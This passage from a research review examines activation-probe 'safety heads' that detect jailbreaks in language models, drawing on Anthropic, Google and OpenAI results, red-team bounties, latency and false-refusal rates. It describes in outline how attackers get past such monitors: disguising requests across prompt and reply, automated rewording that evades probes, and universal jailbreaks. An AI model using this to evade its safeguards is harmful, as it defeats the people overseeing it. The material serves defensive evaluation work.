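A developer could keep the head's weights secret or replace the head regularly. Secrecy would deny attackers their most useful information, but there is little evidence that this works. *Latent Safety Probes* did not test secret weights. Derya and Sunar prepared a new attack for every refitted version of JBShield, so their results don't show whether a prompt that beat the old version would also beat the new one.

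A secret head may not differ much from one an outsider could train on public data. When Zhao and colleagues ran EEG-Defender on Llama 2 with prototypes from Vicuna, it worked almost as well as with Llama 2's own. But Vicuna and Llama 2 are closely related, and an outsider may not have access to a model that similar to a closed commercial one.

### Limiting repeated attempts

Limiting attempts helps most when the attacker has to send every prompt through the developer's service. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only a 10% chance in ten. An attacker who has the weights can search privately and send only the finished prompt, so a limit would do little to stop them.

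Attempts are also hard to count when someone spreads them over time or mixes them with ordinary requests. Some defences therefore record earlier queries and group similar ones to spot a person gradually refining a jailbreak. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that attackers can exploit this grouping, although the researchers tested only their own version of such a defence, not a deployed system.

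## How have safety heads performed in deployed models?

Safety heads have performed well in deployed models as the first stage of a larger system, but there is much less evidence that they can protect a model on their own. Anthropic's system pairs a probe with a separate classifier, and paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. A probe that Google tested by itself missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had reworded. Both companies published their results in January 2026, and OpenAI added safety heads to two of its models in July.

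Anthropic's testers could send prompts and see the outputs, but they couldn't see any weights. The attackers who defeated most research designs had full knowledge of the systems they were attacking.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers worried most about universal jailbreaks, where a single strategy works on most questions in a domain.

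An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Testers got past it by hiding the request in the prompt and having the model write replies that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the prompt together with the reply written so far.

Two of these disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This gives some support to the argument that hiding a request from a detector also makes it harder for the model to answer. But the two losses differed considerably, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

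The probe is linear and reads every layer. At each token t, the software joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long list, ψₜ, and calculates a score:

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b

This is the earlier probe formula before the sigmoid, so a score above 0 means a probability of harm above 0.5.

A single odd word can produce a misleadingly high score. During training, the probe's score at each point is therefore the average over the last 16 tokens:

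z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The score of 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all sixteen scores is about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%.

In use, the software replaces this with a moving average that gives older tokens progressively less weight, so that it has to store only one number between tokens. A window of about 16 tokens worked best in training. Attacks succeeded more often with no smoothing or too much.

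### Sparing harmless openings

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply before it is finished. Suppose two replies begin with the same paragraph about laboratory equipment, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, so its exchange is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful.

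Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the points where the probe's score is high:

loss = Σ uₜ × penalty(y, z̄ₜ), with uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the label, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The sum in the denominator runs over all scored points s in the exchange, so the weights u add to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1.

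Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 3 at three points. Their weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997.

| Label of the exchange | Average penalty, equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.37 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.04 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights would penalise the probe heavily for its two low scores at the start. The new weights give those scores almost no influence, so the probe can score the exchange low until harm appears. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the new weights nearly triple its penalty. This suits a system in which one flag is enough to cut off the reply.

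Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

### How the probe did without a second stage

Cunningham and colleagues first tested the probe alone, on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had kept out of the training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

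When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and every version with fewer layers did worse. The probe also did better than a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost as well as one built from Haiku 4.5.

However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Few ordinary chats concern advanced chemistry or biology, so two detectors with the same refusal rate on WildChat can flag scientists' harmless requests at quite different rates.

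The 1.4% success rate may also be too low. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged the exchange at any point, even if the model had already written something useful, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that this could underestimate the rate. The attacks were also a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to the probe.

The strongest evidence for the probe is that averaging its score with the Haiku-based classifier's score stopped more attacks than using either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less.

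This is probably because the probe made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the jailbreak attempts by each detector's score. The Haiku-based classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with the other text classifier's. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe used the protected model's hidden states, while the text classifiers processed the text directly.

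The team chose the mixing weights on the same attacks it used to measure success, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. This matters little for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

### How the two stages reach a decision

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

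z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose, using invented thresholds, that the probe escalates any exchange scoring above 0.5 and the system refuses when the combined score is above 1. A student asks how a toxic gas damages the lungs, and the probe gives the exchange a score of 2, so it goes to the classifier. If the classifier's score is −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25 and the reply continues. If the classifier's score is 1, the combined score is 1.1 + 0.45 = 1.55 and the system refuses.

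The classifier can override the probe, but the higher the probe's score, the lower the classifier's score must be for the reply to continue. If the probe had scored the exchange at 5, the classifier's score would have had to be below about −3.9.

If the probe gives a harmful exchange a score of 0, the exchange never reaches the classifier, so the classifier can't correct the mistake, however obvious the harm would be from the text. The escalation threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly all attacks, which causes many false alarms at the first stage.

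Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live conversations without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. The 0.05% includes any exchanges that were harmful, so it isn't a false positive rate.

### What the red-teamers found

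Anthropic gave its red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a strategy that got Claude to answer them. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer, and a strategy was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced such answers to more than five of the eight questions.

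Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal jailbreak that could answer all eight questions.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. The universal jailbreaks are those that red-teamers found within Anthropic's bounty programme.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
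|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. Its clearest advantage over them was needing far less computation. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025. This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it does in the table, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

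The differences in vulnerability are also based on very few cases. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, red-teamers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 48% chance of finding no more than one. If it had been as vulnerable as the oldest system, that chance would still have been about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although red-teamers learn from their failures. The results are therefore fair evidence that all these systems are hard to break, but they only weakly suggest that the probe improved the final one.

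The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems protected, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before it tested the two cascades.

The bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one after substantial effort and with automated tools. So even when the programme finds no universal jailbreak, attackers with more skill or better tools might.

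All the red-teaming tested the cascade as a whole. Nobody in the programme attacked the probe alone, so the results can't show how many attacks the second stage stopped after the probe gave a doubtful score.

### Google's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the prompt, at a single layer in the middle of the model. The team trained them on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, many close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the long attacks, a short harmful request came before, inside or after a large amount of ordinary code.

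The main difficulty was turning the scores of a million tokens into one decision. The table compares four methods, and the last row shows the results of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the text.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
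| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.17% | 44.78% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

A plain average of the token scores fails because the harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful request.

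An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this may not be enough in a very long prompt. If each harmful token in the example had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful request would still have only 10% of the total weight, and the overall score would be −0.4. In a prompt with just 1,000 ordinary tokens, the same request would have 99% of the weight and the score would be 4.9. (The paper's text describes attention probes as flagging too many long prompts, but its results show the reverse, with no false alarms and 88% of long attacks missed.)

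Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem, because extra code can't dilute the highest score. But in a prompt with a million harmless tokens, any one of them could score high enough to trigger a false alarm. A larger version of this probe wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and calculates a weighted average at each position:

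window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the evidence of harm at token j, and αⱼ is the weight the probe has learned to give such a token. The probe's final score is the highest window score in the prompt.

Suppose the window has three tokens instead of ten, with values of 6, 4 and −2 and weights of 5, 4 and 1. The window score is the weighted average, (30 + 16 − 2)/10 = 4.4. Code elsewhere in the prompt can't lower that score, and a lone suspicious token counts for less if its neighbours look harmless. Anthropic's smoothing over 16 tokens has much the same purpose.

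Training on long prompts also reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks, from 88% to 1.3%, but it took 22 times as much compute.

### Known jailbreaks and reworded requests

The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. The team created the test prompts by applying published jailbreak methods, such as adding an optimised string, to harmful requests. Many of these methods leave the original request in the prompt, and Doda's experiments suggest that a probe that searches the whole prompt can find it.

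In what Kramár and colleagues call an adaptive test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request, and an automatic check confirmed that the new version still led to a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these prompts, twice as many as Flash did. Earlier experiments had shown that rewording a request can weaken the harm signal.

In this fairly simple attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once and did not try again after a failure. A patient person could make many more attempts. The team had also built a more elaborate version that revised its prompts after feedback, but found it no better.

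Some other probes did better on reworded attacks. One, designed by Google's automated search system AlphaEvolve, missed 27.61% of them. It raised fewer false alarms than the selected probe on three of the four sets of harmless prompts, but it missed 11.28% of known jailbreaks. Only two probes missed fewer reworded attacks than Flash, and both flagged far more harmless prompts. The better of the two missed 3.94% of the attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

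Their table of results doesn't support their further claim that one of their probes did better than all the language models they tested. The table gives a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. Flash scored 2.04%, Pro 2.21%, the probe in question 2.50% and the selected probe 2.64%. The best probes beat only Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three models, which scored 3.71%. The uncertainty is large, so it is reasonable to call the best probes roughly comparable with Flash and Pro.

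Google's cascade has two thresholds and relies on the probe alone when its score is outside them, whereas in Anthropic's even a very high probe score leads to a second check. With thresholds of −1 and 3, for example, Google's system would accept a prompt that scored −2, reject one that scored 4, and send one that scored 1 to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either detector alone, though the error ranges overlap.

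All these figures come from prepared test sets, so they don't measure how often the probes Google runs in Gemini catch attacks or block harmless requests.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Anthropic's one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is not directly comparable with Google's 42% miss rate, because the teams counted different things. Google counted every missed prompt, while Anthropic counted only strategies that worked on at least six of eight questions, so a prompt that got one detailed answer about a weapon would not appear in Anthropic's total. Anthropic's attempts also include all the failed drafts, whereas Google kept only reworded prompts that it had confirmed could draw a harmful answer.

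Anthropic's and Google's results are closer when their tests are more similar. Against fixed collections of jailbreaks, with no second stage, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's probe, and Google's selected probe missed 2.4%. The attacks, thresholds and measures of success still differed, so these figures don't show which probe is better.

Anthropic's probe also reads the reply, which gives it more evidence. A request can be so well disguised that nothing in the prompt looks harmful, but a useful answer usually has to contain the dangerous information in some form. Chua and colleagues found something similar in Llama, where the harm signal returned as the model wrote its answer. Kramár and colleagues call probes on replies an important next step and note that they did not test probes that read every layer.

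Requests about cyberattacks are also harder to police. A request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether a criminal or the program's owner sends it, and ordinary programming questions look similar. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. A weapons probe can be stricter without affecting many people, because few ordinary users ask for anything close to instructions for a nerve agent.

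Anthropic's red-teamers were people with a financial incentive and weeks to work, while Google's reworded prompts came from a single automatic rewrite. That difference alone should have made Anthropic's system look worse. The second stage and the access to replies may explain why it didn't, but neither team separated their effects by giving the same attackers a probe with and without each feature.

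### Use since June 2026

Anthropic has since extended its design to cybersecurity. In June 2026, it released one model in two forms: Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners and Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards, for the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use and escalates suspicious exchanges to a trained language model. The system then combines the two results, as Constitutional Classifiers++ does. Anthropic concentrated its training data on long agentic tasks because they offer the most scope for large-scale abuse.

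When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. This shows that the system reliably recognises undisguised cyber tasks, but it doesn't show that the system resists jailbreaks.

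Anthropic described jailbreaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Within weeks, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result, but it covers only an attack that Anthropic already knew about.

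Fable 5's safeguards also cover far more than weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator thezvi, estimates that they fire on about 5% of a user's ordinary queries, a hundred times the rate for Constitutional Classifiers++. The estimate is informal and includes the biology, AI-development and cyber classifiers.

Some of this breadth was deliberate. Anthropic said in August that it had launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the model while it developed a more precise one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then cut biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1, released in September, still has extra biology and cyber safeguards, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

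In cybersecurity, a more accurate probe would solve only part of the problem. Anthropic notes that a lawful security test often differs from a break-in in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A probe can't reliably determine either from the text of a request, since an attacker can claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

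OpenAI adopted a similar two-step design in July for Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in its GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the software stops showing new text while a separate check is run, and blocks the answer if the check confirms that the content is harmful. Anthropic's test results had left open the problem of how much a user can read before that decision, and the pause limits this.

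OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but warns that they can also hinder harmless users. The increase could reflect more false alarms as well as better detection. In biology, the safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts that red-teamers wrote for a set of new and more dangerous scenarios. Both results cover the whole set of safeguards, not the activation classifiers alone.

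OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 42% of harmful exchanges would miss ten in a row only 0.02% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same technique works every time.

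A safeguard also has to be running. While developing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could help an attacker as much as a jailbreak. Anthropic later disclosed a much larger gap, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described in August. For 11 months, its biology classifiers had not been running on conversations with contractors, which totalled 133 million exchanges.

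Since June, Anthropic has used self-assessment alongside its classifiers. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction and writes a brief judgement of whether the conversation was harmful (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labelled high priority. It also uncovered large-scale misuse in real traffic that Anthropic's other methods, including probes, had missed.

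## What do safety heads cost in delay, computation and refused harmless requests?

A safety head adds very little computation and, if the software around it is well designed, only a few milliseconds of delay. Its main drawback is that it refuses some harmless requests. The number refused in every million ranges from at most 500 for Anthropic's cascade to about 66,700 for EEG-Defender on Vicuna. Rates are much higher for harmless requests that sound alarming.

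### When a head can act

Suppose a 32-layer model takes 1 millisecond (ms) per layer to read a prompt, or 32 ms in all, and then 7 ms to generate each token of its reply.

| What the head reads | Score ready after | What the user has seen | Work a refusal can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, at layer 12 | 12 ms | Nothing | 20 layers of the prompt's pass and the whole reply |
| The prompt, at all layers | 32 ms | Nothing | The whole reply |
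| The first ten tokens of the reply | About 100 ms | Up to ten tokens | The rest of the reply |

An early exit speeds up refusals but not answers, because the model must run all 32 layers to answer a harmless prompt, whichever head screens it. It also saves little computation, because few requests are refused. If EEG-Defender refused 1% of prompts, all at layer 13, the model would skip 19 of its 32 layers for those prompts, saving 0.6% of its total computation on reading prompts. Only a model that never has to answer, such as the detector in *Agent Safety From Within*, can skip its later layers on every input.

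A head that reads the reply has more evidence but acts later. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes one for attacks that force how a reply begins. The head averages the hidden states of the first few reply tokens, and the software replaces the reply with a refusal if its score is above 0.5. The developer has to decide whether to show users those tokens before the head scores them. In the example above, holding back ten tokens would delay every reply by about 70 ms.

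### Stopping a request on a busy server

The example assumes that the software can stop a request as soon as a head flags it, which is difficult on a server that processes requests in batches.

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes a library that runs heads inside vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users. vLLM plans each step for the whole batch before it checks for cancelled requests. If a head flags a prompt at layer 12, the prompt still goes through the remaining layers, and the model usually produces at least one more token before the request stops.

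The same thing happened in a test without batching. A head at layer 6 of GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers, flagged an insult while the model was processing it. The model finished its pass and generated one token, a line break, before the software stopped it. With this kind of software, a mid-layer head saves no more computation than a head at the last layer. Very long prompts could be an exception, because vLLM splits them into pieces that it processes in separate steps, and a head that scores every token could stop the model between pieces.

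A slow head can also delay other users' requests. Khatri's library can make the model wait for the head's result up to a time limit, but in vLLM this pauses every request in the batch. If the head misses the limit, the developer has to choose between letting the request continue unchecked and stopping it, which risks refusing a harmless one. The library can instead run a head in the background, where it doesn't slow the reply but can only record what it finds.

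Batching also removes much of the benefit of skipping layers. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, studied exits built for speed (they are a different team from Sentinel's). If a share p of tokens exits after a fraction r of the layers, a model that handles one request at a time speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p(1 − r))

If 90% of tokens exit a quarter of the way through, the speed-up is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 3.1. But in a batch of 16, all the tokens exit together only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). In the remaining steps, the processor still has to load the weights of the later layers, and loading weights often takes most of the time. On Llama 2 70B, a step took 25.4 ms with 16 requests and 28.1 ms with 47, so removing a few requests from the later layers hardly shortened it. When each token could leave the batch separately,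 the gain was at most 7%. Liu and colleagues recovered a speed-up of about 2.2 by making the tokens that needed the later layers wait and then processing them together.

Early refusal can save even less, because nearly all requests are harmless and need the later layers. However, the measurements cover only the writing of replies. Reading a long prompt takes much more calculation for each weight loaded, so dropping a refused prompt partway through could save more.

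### Measured delay

Khatri and colleagues report that their probes ran in under 1 ms, while generation typically took 50 to 500 ms. They treat this delay as zero because the probe runs alongside the model. That is correct while the model is writing, but if the software waits for the probe's result on the prompt before showing the first word, the probe adds less than 1 ms to the wait, which few users would notice.

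In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) measured the delay for more elaborate heads and for separate guard models. They ran 2,000 prompts from ToxicChat through Llama 3.2 3B, one at a time, and had the model generate one token for each. The heads read the hidden states of every token at every layer. The simplest pools them by a fixed rule, another learns how much weight to give each token and layer, and the largest uses its own attention steps.

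| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak memory | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB | |
| With fixed-pooling head | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB | 73.5 |
| With learned-weight head | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB | 80.5 |
| With attention head | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB | 84.5 |
| After ToxicChat-T5 (0.8 billion parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB | 82.2 |
| After WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB | |
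| After Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB | |

The F1 scores are for detectors trained on ToxicChat. The attention head did best, but it lengthened processing by 52%, although its 35 million parameters are only about 1% of the model's. A head's size can therefore be a poor predictor of the delay it causes. The extra 14 ms would hardly matter, though, in a reply of several hundred tokens.

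The comparison also puts the guard models at a disadvantage, because each one finished before the main model started. If the two ran in parallel without slowing each other down, a user would wait about 97 ms for Llama Guard 3's verdict instead of 123 ms. That is still more than twice the wait with the slowest head, and a second model takes up far more memory than a head.

The largest delays come from moving hidden states. vLLM doesn't normally give access to them, so *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that does. Yu, Xiong and colleagues tested this plug-in on three models at one request per second in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026). The typical wait for the first token rose from 12–34 ms to 152–252 ms because the model had to pause while the software copied each layer's hidden states from the GPU to main memory.

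Copying the hidden states of a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, means moving 262 kilobytes for each token, or 262 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. A head outputs only a single score, so running it on the graphics processor alongside the model could avoid nearly all the copying, but Khatri's library doesn't yet support this.

Yu and colleagues' own system copies the hidden states in the background, which slowed replies by about 6% on average under moderate load. But it can fall behind when it has to copy too much. In a test where the model only read prompts and the system copied data from 325 points in it, the running time rose by 575% to 726%. The operator can then accept the slowdown or skip some requests, but a safety head would not check the skipped requests.

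### How much computation a head needs

A linear probe needs two operations for each number in a hidden state, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate guard model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many as a probe. Cunningham and colleagues use this comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to argue that a probe adds effectively no computation.

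An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), compared how well several methods detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Each detector was trained on about 70,000 AI-written prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers had used to get a harmful answer.

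They also tried a compromise between probes and separate classifiers. They copied the model's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier that takes its input from the layers below. The original last layer still generated the replies.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the model's own | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
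| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than the large separate classifier |
| Large separate classifier | 25% | Slightly worse than one retrained layer |

The computation figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that need the least computation are illustrative rather than measured, because Anthropic keeps its model details confidential.

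The two probes that need the least computation differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens, but one performed much better. The moving-average probe uses the average's highest value, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the score. This improved detection with almost no extra computation.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. On prompts like those in training, the retrained-layer classifiers also did worse than separate classifiers with similar test results. They were stronger on unfamiliar prompts, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest this is because they build on a larger model.

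Nobody attacked these detectors directly. The red-teamers were trying to get past other classifiers on Claude 3.5 models, while the heads ran on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers warn that heads could be relatively weaker under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model being attacked. The study gives good evidence about computation and about detection of existing jailbreaks, but not about how much robustness a developer gives up by choosing the detector that needs less computation.

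### The cost of a cascade

A cascade's average cost per request is

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of computation the two stages use, and e is the share of requests that the first stage escalates. Because harmful requests are rare, e depends almost entirely on how many harmless requests the first stage flags.

In Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers, the first stage used about a third as much computation per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of computation per request, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the first stage with a probe removes almost all of that stage's computation. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports.

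The new system needs 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's oldest design. Anthropic reported that its original classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If its later version of that design added about the same amount, the new system adds less than 1%.

Prepared tests can understate how much computation a cascade will need in use. On stored exchanges, a similar cascade stopped more attacks than its second-stage classifier did alone, using a hundredth of the computation. But with 5.5% of live traffic escalated to that classifier, the cascade uses about an eighteenth.

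A cascade can be more accurate than its second stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes saw this on their fixed test set, because the first stage cleared harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. Only escalated requests wait for the second stage, which is about 1 in 20 in Anthropic's system.

### Why low false positive rates matter so much

Anthropic's cascade flagged 0.05% of live traffic. With EEG-Defender, the share of ordinary requests that Vicuna answered fell by 6.67 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's system looks only for help with certain weapons, while EEG-Defender looks for harm of any kind. The EEG-Defender figure is based on 20 requests out of 300, so the true rate could be roughly 4% to 10%.

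These rates matter so much because misuse is rare. If a share m of requests is harmful, and a detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is

correct flags = md / (md + (1 − m)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 90% of them. The table shows what happens to a million requests.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Correct flags |
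|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 6.67% | 90 | 66,693 | 0.13% |

Even at the lowest false positive rate, only 15% of refusals are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise that share to only 17%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 26%.

When Zhao and colleagues required more harmful votes before EEG-Defender refused, Vicuna answered more harmless requests, but more jailbreaks succeeded. Beyond a certain point, the number of harmless requests answered rose more slowly and the number of successful jailbreaks rose faster.

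A developer has to decide how many more harmless requests to refuse in order to stop one more harmful one. Suppose that, in the example above, a lower threshold raised the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. Per million requests, the system would stop five more harmful ones and refuse about 9,500 more harmless ones, or about 1,900 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be acceptable if the harmful requests were about nerve agents, but not if they were for insults.

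Many studies can't measure performance at such low rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided ordinary AUC for this reason and scored their detectors at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. But even 0.1% is twice the rate at which Anthropic's later system flagged live traffic. Test sets are also often too small. A head that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than 0.05%, a researcher would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

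### Easy and hard test sets

A head can also look better than it is if the harmless prompts in a test are too easy. Requests for recipes or travel plans share few words with harmful requests, so they cause few false alarms. OR-Bench and the harmless part of XSTest instead use prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* set an early-layer and a middle-layer probe on Vicuna to flag 1% of 805 general instructions. That rate did not hold for other collections of harmless prompts, so a developer can't assume that a head set to flag 1% of ordinary instructions will flag 1% of other harmless prompts. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

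False refusals also add up when developers combine safeguards. The researchers used the results of the seven safeguards tested separately to predict that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

Inner-layer heads also flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Doda's last-token heads flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in safety classifier whose safe-or-unsafe output controls the later layers. The model refused "How can I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill". When the researchers forced the classifier's output to "unsafe", the model refused every prompt, so a false alarm in this design always leads to a refusal.

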